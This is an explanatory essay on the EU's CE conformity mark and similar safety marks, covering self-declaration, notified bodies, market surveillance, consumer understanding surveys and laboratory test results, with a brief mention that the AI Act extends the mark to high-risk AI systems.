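# What conformity marks tell buyers, and what AI safety certification can learn from them

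## What the CE mark states and who checks it

A conformity mark is a sign on a product stating that it meets a set of rules or standards. Europeans most often see the CE mark, short for *Conformité Européenne*, which appears on products such as teddy bears, washing machines and petrol pumps. The manufacturer uses it to declare that the product meets the European Union laws that apply to it. Goods that carry the mark can be sold throughout the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and in Switzerland and Turkey.

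The CE mark is a company's own declaration that the product it is selling meets EU requirements. Sometimes an outside body must first examine the product, its design or the factory, but many goods need no such check. Shoppers tend to assume the mark means more than it legally does. The EU's AI Act extends the mark to high-risk AI systems, so the mark's record on simpler goods, which a laboratory can test, now matters for software too.

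### From national rules to a common mark

European countries used to write their own product rules, which kept foreign goods out. *Products sold on the European market* (2017), an audit of the CE system by the Netherlands Court of Audit, gives the example of a Spanish bicycle helmet that German shops could not sell because it did not meet German safety requirements.

Brussels first tried to replace the national rules with detailed common ones, product by product. This method, listed as the "Old Approach" in the European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), was slow because ministers had to agree on technical details. In 1985 they settled on a "New Approach", under which legislators would set only the safety results that a product must achieve and standards committees would work out the details. In 1993 the Council added standard procedures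 for proving conformity, called modules, and rules for using the CE mark. A 2008 package replaced these and still governs the system. Ashton (2026) describes its two parts in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. One is a decision with model provisions for every product law, so that toys and lifts come under consistent rules. The other is a regulation on accreditation, the official check that a certifier is competent and independent.

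The CE mark serves both free trade and protection, but the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that the EU created the system mainly to make the single market efficient and only secondarily for safety and the environment. The European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC on the safety of toys* (2009) fits that reading. It requires member states to presume that a toy with the CE mark complies, and it forbids them to obstruct the sale of toys that do comply. Both duties fall on governments, and buyers have no formal role in the system.

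### One toy from design to shop

To find out how unsafe goods end up on sale, the Netherlands Court of Audit traced the supply chain of an unnamed toy that inspectors had already reported as dangerous. The company behind the toy shipped components from China and assembled them in the Netherlands, which legally made it the manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties.

Those duties begin with the essential requirements, which are short and general. A toy must not endanger anyone who uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". Its edges and cords must pose as little risk of injury as possible, and its parts must not pose a risk of strangulation. The manufacturer must also analyse the toy's hazards, including chemicals, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity, and assess how far a child might be exposed to them.

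These legal requirements are too general to build a toy from. The numbers and test methods are in harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that committees write at the Commission's request. For toys the main series is EN 71, with parts on mechanical hazards, on flammability and on metals such as lead that can leach out. Using the standards is voluntary, but a toy that meets them has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities take it to satisfy the legal requirements that the standard covers. More than 3,500 harmonised standards supported the CE laws in 2016. Large companies have the most say in writing them, because committee work takes time and money that small firms and consumer groups rarely have. In the Netherlands the government is usually only an informal committee member.

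This presumption is only as reliable as the standard behind it. The auditors' other case was a camping cooker with the gas cylinder beside the ring instead of underneath. It met the harmonised standard, which made no allowance for large pans. Users put large pans on it, the cylinder overheated, and a series of accidents caused serious injuries.

The manufacturer then compiles a technical file showing how the toy meets the requirements, and keeps it for ten years after the toy goes on the market. A national inspectorate can require the manufacturer to hand over the file, normally within 30 days, but competitors and customers do not get to see it. The manufacturer also draws up a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the toy. It may put the letters CE on the toy, its label or its packaging only after completing all these steps. From 1 August 2030, a digital passport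 that opens from a code on the toy will replace the declaration, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *New EU Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 published* (2025).

The Dutch company judged its toy compliant at launch, and a number of batches met the requirements. The company then gradually phased out its checks on incoming components. It failed to notice when the supplier switched to a different raw material for one of them, and the toy ended up with far too much phthalate, a chemical that softens plastic. The declaration had been true at launch and was now false, but nothing on the box had changed. The directive requires manufacturers to have procedures for keeping series production compliant, but they must test samples of toys already on sale only "when deemed appropriate" to the risk. Testing is expensive because a laboratory has to check every colour in a toy separately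 for heavy metals, and manufacturers weigh that cost against the chance of an accident or an inspection.

### Who has to look before sale

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing, before sale, that a product meets the requirements. Each product law sets how much of the assessment an outside body must do. The least demanding route is self-declaration, or Module A, in which the manufacturer tests and documents the product and declares its conformity without an outside body. A toy maker uses this route when harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and it has applied them in full.

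A toy needs a type examination, Module B, if the standards do not exist, if the maker has departed from them, or if the authorities have published one with a restriction. A maker can also ask for the examination voluntarily. An outside body studies the technical design and specimens of critical parts, and if satisfied it issues a certificate with a colour picture of the toy and a list of the tests. It must review the certificate at least every five years. Because the requirement depends on how well the toy fits the standards, a conventional toy can be sold without outside examination even if its factory is careless. For lifts, gas appliances and some medical devices, the requirement for an outside body depends on how dangerous the product is.

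Type examination is also limited to the design phase, as the European Commission stresses in its guidance on toys. Under Module C, which follows it, the manufacturer alone makes sure that the toys leaving the factory match the approved type. A switch of raw material like the one in the Dutch case would happen after the examination was over.

For riskier goods, the law can require an outside body to check production. Under Module D, that body approves the factory's quality system and audits it regularly. Module H extends the approved system to design, and the approval can then largely replace examination of the product. Such an approval is close to a management-system certificate, a statement that an organisation follows set procedures. PIP, the French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, held an approval of this kind.

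The outside examiners are called notified bodies. They are private-law organisations in an open market, so a Hungarian manufacturer can choose a Belgian one on price. National governments appoint them through a notifying authority (in the Netherlands, the ministries), which assesses whether a candidate is competent and independent. If the candidate passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the candidate is accredited and two months if it is not. The authority must also monitor the bodies it has appointed, and suspend or withdraw the notification of any that fall short.

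Accreditation has become the usual route to becoming a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2017), accredited bodies held 82.6% of all notifications in November 2017, up from 48.4% at the end of 2009. National accreditation bodies also inspect one another, and their 2016 peer reviews produced 135 findings that needed correcting. The law forbids a notified body to tie its assessors' pay to the number of assessments or their results, but the body's own income still depends on manufacturers choosing it. Manufacturers, inspectorates and notified bodies told the Netherlands Court of Audit that quality varied widely, with some bodies competing on quality and others on price.

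If a notified body took part in checking production, its four-digit number follows the letters CE. This number is the only clue a buyer can see about who checked the product. The camping cooker had one, but the notified body with that number told the auditors that it had approved a similar design and had never assessed that cooker.

### "Not watertight"

Because the CE mark relies so heavily on the manufacturer's word, public authorities inspect and test products already on sale, which is called market surveillance. They can demand the manufacturer's technical file, order tests at its expense if it does not provide the file, and have dangerous products withdrawn or recalled. They warn each other through an alert system called Safety Gate, formerly RAPEX.

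Their capacity is small. In 2015 the five Dutch inspectorates checked 3,722 products with a CE mark, and supervising the CE rules took 1.2% of their combined budget. About six million containers of non-food goods were arriving in Dutch ports from China each year, and the consumer safety authority could examine about 300 of them, or one in 20,000. Customs picks out risky cargoes, so a suspicious container was more likely to be examined. Newer figures suggest that capacity is also small across the EU. Ashton reports checks on 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, slightly more than the year before. The rate of customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024 because the number of shipments rose so fast.

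The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* concludes that the CE system is "not watertight", mainly because it has a built-in conflict of interest: the company that must protect the public also profits from the sale. Established brands have a reputation to lose, but some small traders do not. These traders buy a cheap container of goods in China, sell the contents without assessing them, and close the business if anything goes wrong, sometimes reopening under another name. Honest firms also fail to comply, because the law is extensive and complex, and small companies and start-ups often do not know it.

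The other big weakness is that countries share one market but inspect products separately. Poland deployed the equivalent of 2,477 full-time inspectors and Italy 1,116, while Malta, Ireland and Romania each had fewer than 50. A product that enters through a lax country can then be sold in all the others. Of 8,779 alerts about CE products between 2005 and 2015, other countries acted on only 1,769. In the summer of 2015, a Dutch and a German inspectorate both tested the phthalate toy without knowing about each other's tests.

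This evidence explains how unsafe products get through, but not how many do. The auditors chose two products that they already knew had failed, and they could examine only the Dutch part of the system. They reached their best-known figure, about 800 dangerous CE products withdrawn each year, by filtering alerts to keep the product groups subject to the CE rules (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2017). The alerts do not record whether a product met the rules on the mark. Alert totals in general are also a poor measure of this. Safety Gate carried 4,671 alerts in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, but cosmetics made up the largest share, and they do not bear the CE mark.

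Inspection results are also a poor guide to the whole market. Between 2010 and 2013, more than 30% of inspected toys and 55% of inspected construction products failed to comply fully with EU requirements. Inspectors try to look where they expect problems, so these are not random samples. Buyers also can't tell from these percentages how many products had safety failures, meaning defects that could hurt someone, because non-compliance covers any breach of the rules, including a missing document. The Commission has said that nobody can know what share of products on the market breaks the rules.

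The European Commission is nonetheless trying to tighten them. In September 2026 it was preparing a law that would introduce liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

### How much a mark can tell a buyer

Withdrawals of marked products make good headlines, but they cannot settle whether a mark is informative. A useful mark may sit on some dangerous goods, and a useless one may sit on a great many safe ones. What counts is how much more often safe products carry it than unsafe ones. That is the likelihood ratio of the mark:

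P(marked | safe) / P(marked | unsafe)

The ratio is the probability that a safe product carries the mark divided by the probability that an unsafe one does. If the ratio is 1, the buyer learns nothing about safety from the mark.

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 products, 900 are safe. In both versions below, 98% of the safe products carry the mark. The versions differ only in how many unsafe products carry it.

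| | Marked, safe | Marked, unsafe | Unmarked, safe | Unmarked, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of unsafe products carry the mark | 882 | 90 | 18 | 10 |
| 10% of unsafe products carry the mark | 882 | 10 | 18 | 90 |

When 90% of the unsafe products carry the mark, 972 of 1,000 products have it, and 882 of those, or 90.7%, are safe. A buyer who ignored the mark and picked at random would have had a 90% chance of a safe product. In terms of odds, a product is 9 to 1 likely to be safe before the buyer looks for the mark. Finding the mark multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.98 / 0.90 or about 1.09, which gives 9.8 to 1.

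A missing mark is more informative than a present one. Of the 28 unmarked products, 10 (36%) are unsafe, compared with 10% of the whole market. Avoiding unmarked products is therefore decent advice here, although the mark is not a good reason to trust a product. The advice rarely helps, because fewer than 3 products in 100 lack the mark.

Nearly all the information in a mark comes from keeping it off unsafe products. When only 10% of the unsafe products carry the mark, the ratio rises to 9.8 and 98.9% of marked products are safe. The buyer's risk falls from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 89, with no change to the safe products. Marking every safe product in the original market would have raised the ratio only from 1.09 to 1.11.

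How much the mark tells a buyer depends on what deters the maker of a bad product from using it. Printing two letters costs nothing. A trader with a container of untested goods mainly risks an inspector opening it, and the Dutch port figures suggest that this risk can be small. A careless company, like the one with the toy, does not know it is taking a risk. Requiring the mark by law makes matters worse for the buyer. Where a toy cannot legally be sold without a CE mark, leaving it off is the quickest way to attract attention, so dishonest makers have a strong reason to print it. Bad toys then carry the mark almost as often as good ones, and the ratio moves towards 1. Laboratories can measure how close it gets by buying and testing marked and unmarked goods.

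### Sorting and raising the floor

A mark with a ratio of 1 can still make buyers safer. Suppose the invented market had no rules at first, and a new law then requires the mark on every product. To declare conformity honestly, many makers test their products for the first time and fix the problems they find. Inspectors remove some of the remaining unsafe products. The number of unsafe products falls from 100 to 30 in every 1,000, and all 1,000 carry the mark. Buyers still can't use the mark to pick out the safer products, because every product has it.

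A safety mark can sort products, which means distinguishing safe ones from unsafe ones so that buyers can choose. It can also raise the floor, which means making the whole market safer, whatever buyers choose. A mark that the law requires on everything can do a lot to raise the floor while doing little to sort. The CE mark is of this kind. Every teddy bear in a European shop, for example, must have one.

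After the alerts of 2015, the Dutch toy's plasticiser content fell below the legal limit. That November, the auditors went to a Dutch shop and bought a toy with the same barcode as the one in the alert. It was the new, safe version, but the company had decided to use up its large stock of old packaging, so a parent who had read the warning could not have told from the box which version was inside.

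The two services also need different evidence. Testing marked goods against unmarked ones measures how well the mark sorts products, but a poor result leaves open whether the law behind the mark has helped. Finding that out requires comparing the same kind of goods before and after the rule came in, or in a country with the rule and one without it. Such comparisons are harder to arrange because the unregulated market has usually gone by the time anyone tries to study it.

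## What shoppers think the CE mark means

Even a mark with a high likelihood ratio doesn't help a buyer who never looks at it. The fullest evidence on how buyers understand the CE mark comes from Britain, where the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national regulator for consumer goods, commissioned regular YouGov surveys of the public starting in 2020.

For the eighth round of its survey, OPSS (2024) had YouGov question 10,060 adults online in July 2024. A random 2,490 of them were also asked about marks, and for each one they chose from a list the definition closest to what they thought it meant. For the CE mark, 25% correctly answered that the product conforms to the European Economic Area's health, safety and environmental protection standards, 35% did not know, and 40% gave another answer.

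Some people say they look for the CE mark without knowing what it means. When buying an electrical appliance, 39% said they would look for it, and 28% said so for toys. The same people also answered questions about the mark's meaning, so at least 14% would look for it on an appliance but couldn't pick its meaning from a list. About 24% would look for it on furniture, which the CE rules generally don't cover.

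The British certifier BSI awards the Kitemark to products that its certification arm has assessed, so someone other than the maker has checked them. Only 20% of shoppers knew that it means a product has been tested against a recognised industry standard, and almost as many (19%) thought it meant that the product conforms to UK standards. About a third (35%) would look for the Kitemark on electrical appliances, nearly the same share as for the CE mark. Shoppers seem to treat the two marks much alike, although the CE mark often rests only on the maker's own declaration. They do better with self-explanatory signs, and 55% understood the age warning on toys, which shows a child's face.

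YouGov asked the public the same questions in the summer of 2022, for OPSS (2023), and again in 2023, for OPSS's sixth survey round.

| Share of UK adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right meaning of the CE mark | 22% | 23% | 25% |
| Did not know | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Chose another answer | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| Would look for the CE mark on electrical appliances | 36% | 41% | 39% |
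| Picked the right meaning of the Kitemark | 18% | 20% | 20% |

The third row is the remainder after subtracting the other CE answers. "Don't know" fell by ten points in two years and right answers rose by three, so wrong answers made up most of the difference. The habit of looking for the mark shows no clear trend, since the rise in 2023 only returned it to its 2021 level. These are probably the last figures in the series. According to OPSS's *Your voice matters* (2026), the ninth round was the final one, and it concentrated on harm from unsafe products.

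### Who did the checking

The answer that OPSS counts as right is a fair summary of the law, but it leaves out who did the checking. Someone who believes that a government laboratory tests every kettle would choose it, and so would an engineer who knows that the manufacturer usually declares its own product compliant. In a 2022 focus group, one parent was happy to buy a CE-marked product because it had been "tested and passed European safety checks". That parent would probably have got the question right, but for most toys and kettles the law does not require anyone except the manufacturer to run those checks. YouGov did not ask who people thought was behind the mark, so these figures don't show what share of people understand self-declaration. My guess is that it is well below 25%.

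Official advice can also be unclear about what the mark means. An undated press release for Christmas shoppers from the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) calls the mark the manufacturer's declaration, then a few lines later presents it as proof that the product has undergone safety testing. NSAI also reported an online survey of 984 people, in which 49% did not recognise the real CE mark when they saw it beside a fake. If those were the only two choices, guessing would give about the same result. Yet 92% of respondents knew what the letters stand for, and 56% said they always look for the mark on toys and electrical goods. The survey was part of a "Christmas Quiz", so the respondents were probably keener than the average shopper.

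Learning to spot a badly drawn mark offers limited protection, because a dishonest trader can copy the correct one. Maurice Buckley, NSAI's chief executive at the time, conceded that because of counterfeiting and misuse, a marked product is never guaranteed to be safe. He also advised shoppers not to buy a toy or electrical product that lacks the mark. That advice has a firmer basis, because a missing mark is more informative than a present one.

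### What people do when they shop

Nearly half of British adults told YouGov in 2024 that they usually look for safety labels. But when people had to choose the three things that mattered most in a particular purchase, only 9% chose safety, while 57% chose price. Even for baby products, only 27% chose safety. This may reflect trust rather than carelessness, since 83% expect a product to be safe whatever it costs, and 74% agree that products sold in the UK are generally safe because of regulation. People who trust regulation to keep products safe have little reason to look for a mark.

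OPSS (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 2,073 people who had recently bought something on an online marketplace such as eBay or Etsy. When asked what most influenced them to trust that a product was safe, 31% named reviews and recommendations of the product, and 13% named a kitemark or quality trademark. Reviews were also the most common way to judge whether the marketplace itself was legitimate, with 58% saying they would check them before buying.

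YouGov then asked about one actual purchase. Only 16% had looked for safety certifications or labels, and 26% had taken no steps to check safety. Among buyers of large appliances, 44% had looked for labels, but 39% of toy buyers hadn't checked safety. Those who hadn't checked most often said they had assumed the product would be safe.

The 16% is not directly comparable with the 39% who would look for a CE mark on electrical goods, because it covers many kinds of product, all bought online, where the listing may not show the label. Both figures are also self-reported. *Online Marketplaces Consumer Journeys* (2023), a research project for OPSS, observed 30 people re-enacting a recent purchase, 15 of them wearing eye-tracking equipment. None of the 15 fixated on product safety information at any point. That is a tiny group, and they had already chosen the product once, but the result fits the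 survey answers.

The same researchers then ran an experiment in which 3,600 people shopped for oven gloves, a lamp and a child's toy on imitation versions of Amazon and Etsy. Some participants saw a "verified seller" badge beside certain sellers' names. Only 18% remembered it on the Amazon-style site and 30% on the Etsy-style one. Of those who remembered it, 52% wrongly believed that the marketplace had checked the safety of all its products, compared with 35% of people who shopped without badges. People who notice badges may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the badge may not account for the whole gap.

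In an experiment with a "verified seller" badge, just over half of those who remembered the badge said it had affected what they bought, but participants chose the badged products about as often as chance would predict. Although the badge was not a CE mark and participants weren't spending their own money, the experiment is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much a mark matters to them.

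A plain warning informed people better. When every product page carried a message that the marketplace did not verify third-party sellers' safety checks, the share of participants who knew this rose from 9% to 33%. The message did not seem to change which products they chose, which is unsurprising, since it appeared on all of them. In their *Online marketplaces safety campaign* of late 2025, British officials still told shoppers to check listings for the CE mark or UKCA, the British mark that covers most of the same goods, after telling them to research the seller and read the reviews.

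### The safety mark that Europe decided against

In the summer of 2007, companies recalled large numbers of unsafe toys that carried the CE mark. In response, the European Parliament asked whether Europe needed a consumer safety mark in addition to the CE mark. The European Commission answered in *Feasibility of a consumer safety mark* (2008), a staff analysis that drew on an online consultation with 1,246 replies and on 300 interviews with consumers in five countries.

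In a survey at the end of 1999, 34% of respondents thought that the CE logo meant "manufactured in Europe". In interviews in 2008, 47% of interviewees could explain what it meant.

The case for a new mark was strongest for goods that makers certify themselves, because an independent test would add a check that the law did not require. The Commission accepted that the value of such a test was at least arguable, and some replies also supported this case. Of the market surveillance authorities that answered, 79% thought that independently tested products gave a better guarantee of safety. About three quarters of the consumers asked said they would pay extra for certain products in return for reassurance about safety, although such answers are weak evidence of what people will pay.

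The Commission had several objections to a second mark. Where the law already required an outside test, the mark could only certify the same requirements again, at extra cost. A voluntary mark would suggest that safety came in grades, when the law allowed only one level, and shoppers might conclude that unmarked goods were dangerous. A mandatory mark would make the CE mark redundant on many products. It would also be hard to decide which goods counted as consumer products, since both builders and amateurs buy drills, for example. Forgers could also copy a new mark as easily as the CE mark.

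Most businesses and authorities that replied were unenthusiastic about a new mark. Of the companies, 84% saw no added value in it and 80% would not go through certification to get it. Only 12% of the authorities thought a voluntary mark could have prevented the toy recalls, while 63% thought it could not. The authorities wanted better enforcement, and more than half said they lacked the staff and resources to enforce even existing laws. The Commission acknowledged that the replies were not a representative sample, and companies had an interest in avoiding the cost.

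The Commission concluded that a new mark might create more problems than it solved. It chose to keep the CE mark, strengthen market surveillance and border controls, and run an information campaign. Any understanding of the mark that the British gained from that campaign had largely faded by 2022.

The Commission's argument about a single level of safety is somewhat doubtful, because an independent test could make a toy more likely to meet the requirements without creating a second level. The Commission reasoned that a product either meets the requirements or does not, so the CE mark, "if used properly", means safety. But the Parliament was worried about toys whose makers had not used the mark properly. Shoppers cannot see whether a toy complies, so they have to judge how likely it is.

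The Commission also pointed out that many dangerous products in the EU's alert system had passed third-party certification. That is a good reason not to trust certificates blindly, but a list of failures cannot show whether certified products fail less often than self-declared ones.

The practical objection is harder to answer because the authorities did not have enough people to check the old mark, let alone a new one.

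### Readers other than shoppers

The Commission had also considered abolishing the CE mark, but most of the organisations and companies it consulted objected, partly because authorities use the mark too. Of the authorities that replied in 2008, 67% used it as an indicator that a product met the safety requirements. A customs officer cannot test a container of toys on the quayside but can see at once whether the mark is missing, and a missing mark is a reason to hold the goods. The Commission feared that without the mark, officials would lose a visible sign of compliance and goods would move less freely between countries.

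The mark matters in court because it ties a company to a claim. An authority that finds too much phthalate in a toy can also show that the company's declaration was false. In 2008 the Commission was also seeking to protect the mark as intellectual property, which it expected would let competitors sue over misuse and let courts impose fines and damages.

Retailers are the third group. EU toy law requires shops to check that a toy bears the mark before selling it, so if they do, a parent can benefit from the mark without knowing what it means. Many buyers rely on others to check safety. Among marketplace users who had not checked their purchase, 20% had trusted the seller or brand to make sure it was safe, and 18% had trusted the marketplace. But in the shopping experiment, only 9% of people who saw no warning knew that marketplaces do not verify safety checks for everything sold on their sites.

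## Household goods: self-declared and certified products in the laboratory

Shoppers mostly assume that somebody has already made sure a kettle is safe. Regulators and trade bodies have tested that assumption by buying household goods and sending them to laboratories. The failure rates range from 0% for refrigerators to 100% for pool chlorinators, both in the same programme in Australia and New Zealand. Much of that spread comes from how the testers chose the goods and what they counted as a failure.

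### Popular products in Britain

The least alarming of the large studies comes from the Office for Product Safety and Standards (2023), the regulator that commissioned the British surveys of shoppers. Between October 2021 and March 2022 it bought 50 models in each of 15 categories, including dolls, kettles, phone chargers and scented candles, half online and half in shops. To find popular models, its buyers looked in shops for the products with the most shelf space and asked staff what sold best, and online they sorted by best-sellers or number of reviews. They took no more than five models from one brand or retailer. The results for smart speakers were incomplete, which left 14 categories and 700 products.

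Of the 700 popular products, 360 met every requirement that the laboratory tested and 340 did not. The regulator's risk assessors judged that 81 of the failures, about 1 in 9 of all the products, could cause harm. These included 42 of the 350 products from online sellers and 39 of the 350 from shops. Most of the other failures had faults such as a missing warning or address.

The figure of 81 depends on the assessors' judgement. In just five of the categories, 90 products failed physical tests, so the assessors must have treated some of those failures as minor. Nine scatter cushions, for example, failed a fire test, mostly because they burned for too long after the flame was removed. The assessors rated the risk as low because a cushion contains nothing that could start a fire.

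They were much more worried about phone chargers. When the laboratory dropped them, 18 of the 50 broke open and exposed live parts at 230 volts. For chargers, shops did better than websites, with 14 of 25 complying fully against 7 of 25. Sellers later recalled or delisted some of the dangerous ones.

Button batteries did worst. If a child swallows one, it can burn through the oesophagus and kill. The laboratory pushed, bent, twisted and tore the packaging to see whether the battery came out, and 43 of the 50 packs failed. All 50 also had inadequate warnings. But the laboratory tested the batteries against a voluntary British specification, while it tested the other products mostly against legal requirements. Excluding the batteries raises the compliance rate from 51% to 55%, or 360 of 650 products.

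The regulator declined to estimate a national rate from these results. Its buyers chose popular models instead of random ones and visited shops in only five parts of England. The laboratory tested only five of the 15 categories against every applicable requirement, so some products that passed might have failed a test that it didn't run. Popular models are probably safer than the average product on sale, which would also make the results too favourable. But the regulator included some products because it was worried about them, which would have the opposite effect, and the net bias is unknown.

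The study is also weaker evidence about conformity marks than its size suggests. Candles, cushions, cosmetics, nightwear and loose batteries did not need a mark. In the eight categories that did, from headphones to oven gloves, 195 of 400 products complied fully. The regulator broke down its results by product and place of purchase, but not by whether the goods carried a mark.

### The certifiers' own study

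In 2022, members of the TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, bought 120 electrical products in seven EU countries, including heaters, irons, hair dryers and battery chargers. All had a CE mark based on the manufacturer's own declaration, and none showed any sign of an outside assessment. An independent laboratory found that 85 of the 120 failed, and 28 of those were dangerous enough to put someone in hospital, cause permanent injury or start a fire.

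The other 57 failures involved more than missing addresses. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), an account by a Norwegian certifier, the laboratory left out the parts of the standards unrelated to safety. It kept the requirements on warnings, so a heater with a poor instruction leaflet could still count as a failure. The fairest summary is that 71% broke a safety clause and 23% were dangerous.

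That second figure is twice the British one, but the British sample included many dolls, candles and make-up products. Among the British chargers, 36% exposed live parts, so the two studies' results for electrical goods may not differ much.

The association's members sell the outside checks that these products lacked, so they had a commercial interest in the results. The laboratory had no ties to the association, so this interest is a poor reason to dismiss its results, but it is a better reason to question the study's design. The buyers left out every product with a certification mark, so the results cannot show that certified toasters are any better. The members also chose the products themselves. Nemko describes the selection as random, but one of the buyers was Intertek's chief certification officer in Sweden, who chose 20 products in four Stockholm shops. Someone in that job could easily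 pick the more dubious-looking toaster without meaning to.

The industry also overstated the trend. The 15% in the title of Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) is a rise of 15 percentage points in failures of every kind, while the dangerous share rose by 6 points, from 17% to 23%. At the old rate, about 20 of the 120 products tested would have been dangerous. The testers found 28, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

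LightingEurope (2025), an association of lighting manufacturers, tested 15 LED strips and children's night lights from online sellers, and all 15 failed the safety standards. The association's members compete with those sellers, so it had an interest in the result.

Public authorities, which sell neither certificates nor products, have found mixed results. In CASP, a joint EU project, national authorities tested 73 travel adaptors. In the laboratory, 58 failed at least one requirement, and 62 failed a separate check on labels and instructions. But all 73 resisted abnormal heat and fire, a clear improvement on earlier projects. Sweden's electrical safety authority, Elsäkerhetsverket, examined air fryers and found that most had only small gaps in their instructions. It banned the sale of one for serious administrative failings.

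### Goods that need an outside certificate

To find out whether outside checks help, we can look at goods that must have them. The Electrical Equipment Safety System (EESS) in Australia and New Zealand sorts household electrical equipment into three risk levels. Equipment at level 3, the highest, needs a certificate of conformity from a regulator or a recognised certifier before it goes on sale. For the lower levels, the supplier's own declaration is enough.

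Regulators there buy and test some of this equipment every year. According to EESS's *Check Testing Report 2022-2023* (2026), 57 of 93 level 3 models passed. All ten refrigerators passed, as did 12 of 15 portable fans and 18 of 25 power boards. All ten pool chlorinators failed. They all had faulty markings, and some had worse problems too. The regulators grade failures by severity from 1 to 5, and no model reached category 5.

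The 39% failure rate probably overstates how often certified goods fail, because the regulators picked types of equipment with a history of accidents, recalls or failed tests, then chose the tests that each type seemed most likely to fail. Some of the goods may also never have had the certificate. Atkins (2022) reports that 11 of 22 LED lamps failed in the 2019–2020 round. Seven of those 11, including the two with the most serious faults, were missing from the register on which the law requires suppliers to list them, so their suppliers had evaded the scheme. The other four were registered, so their failures are more direct evidence against the scheme.

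The 2021–2022 programme was meant to cover all three levels, which could have allowed a comparison between certified and self-declared goods. Covid, floods and a shortage of laboratory time reduced it to two products, submersible pumps and DC isolators (switches that cut off direct current, for instance from solar panels). Seven of the 15 models passed, according to EESS (2025). The isolator tests show that laboratory results can change when tests are repeated. Some isolators narrowly failed tests of fire resistance and waterproofing, then passed when the laboratory repeated them, and the regulators cut the severity from category 4 to category 2.

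We can't tell from these studies whether certification explains why certified goods passed 61% of the time in Australia and New Zealand, while self-declared goods passed 29% of the time in the TIC Council's study. The certified goods were suspect types of equipment that were given a few hand-picked tests, while the self-declared goods were toasters and hair dryers that were given a different set. The differences in products or tests could also explain the gap.

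### Marked and unmarked goods side by side

A better comparison would put marked and unmarked versions of the same product through the same test. The best example is a small Canadian study.

In 2015 the consumer regulators of the United States, Canada and Mexico began a project on chargers. They concentrated on models without outside certification, and every uncertified USB charger they tested failed several tests. Health Canada's *Consensus paper* reports that chargers with only a CE mark did as badly as those with no mark at all. It gives no counts, and the regulators had added some tests of their own to those in the standards, so the failure rate was bound to be high. Still, if the marked chargers did no better, North American buyers could learn nothing from the CE mark. It has no legal force there, and anyone can print it.

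Canada is stricter, with provincial and territorial laws requiring anything that plugs into the wall to carry the mark of an accredited certification body. In 2017–2018 inspectors tested 67 chargers without such a mark, and the results led to 40 recalls, according to Health Canada's *Archived Consumer Product Enforcement Summary Report*.

Two years later they sampled 56 chargers, this time including marked ones, and asked the certifiers whether each mark was genuine. The laboratory then ran an electric strength test, which applies a high voltage to see whether the insulation holds. The counts below are tallied from the product list in Health Canada's *Archived Cyclical Enforcement Project 2019-2020*.

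| | Passed | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark with no problem found | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Mark that the certifier had not authorised | 18 | 5 | 22% |
| No recognised mark | 8 | 4 | 33% |

A buyer who only looks for a mark gets a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, because 38 of the 46 chargers that passed had one, as did 6 of the 10 that failed. A buyer who could also check with the certifier could count only the marks in the first row, which would raise the ratio to about 4.3 (20 of 46 against 1 of 10).

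These counts are very small. If one more charger in the first row had failed, the higher ratio would fall to about 2.3. The inspectors also chose chargers that looked likely to fail, so the figures do not describe the Canadian market, and passing a single test does not make a charger safe. But the pattern makes sense. An outside mark is informative when a certifier backs it, and much less so when sellers can use it without permission. Not all of those sellers were dishonest, since several corrected the certification and kept selling.

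Sweden's chemicals agency, Kemikalieinspektionen, checked 209 mostly cheap electrical products, such as headphones, lamps and USB gadgets, for banned substances (*Tillsyn av hemelektronik 2025*, 2026). It found that 63 products contained too much of these substances, usually lead in the solder, and 52 of those 63 had a CE mark. Of all 209 products, 14 lacked the mark.

Of the 146 products within the limits, 143 (98%) had the mark, as did 83% of the 63 over the limits. The ratio for the mark, calculated from those figures, is therefore about 1.2, not far from the ratio in the invented market where 90% of unsafe products carried the mark. Without looking for the mark, a buyer had a 70% chance of picking a product within the limits. Choosing a product with the mark raised that to 73%.

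A missing mark was far more informative, since 11 of the 14 unmarked products exceeded the limits. The agency advises consumers not to buy electrical products without a CE mark, and warns companies not to rely on the mark when they buy stock.

Again, these were goods that the agency expected to find problems with. The result also covers only chemicals, and the agency says that the substances pose no acute risk to the user. A headphone cable with too much plasticiser may still be electrically safe. The share of non-compliant products with a CE mark does seem to be stable. Kemikalieinspektionen's *Beredskapsvaror och varor som ska skydda barn* (2025), the agency's previous check of another group of products, found the mark on 31 of the 38 that broke the same limits.

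### Why the United States refused self-declaration

American regulators have had little evidence of this kind when deciding whether to accept a manufacturer's word. The consumer regulator, the CPSC, requires outside certification for electric toys but not for other electrical goods. Many retailers and some states and cities require it anyway.

The workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), is stricter. It allows many kinds of electrical equipment to be used at work only if a laboratory it recognises, such as UL, has certified them. The European Commission asked OSHA to accept the manufacturer's declaration instead, which would have spared European exporters the extra certification. OSHA invited public comments in 2008 and rejected the request in 2010.

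OSHA was not convinced that self-declaration would protect workers as well as the laboratories did. Self-declaration also depends on market surveillance, which OSHA could not provide. It has authority over employers, had no budget for testing goods already on sale, and could not order a manufacturer to recall anything.

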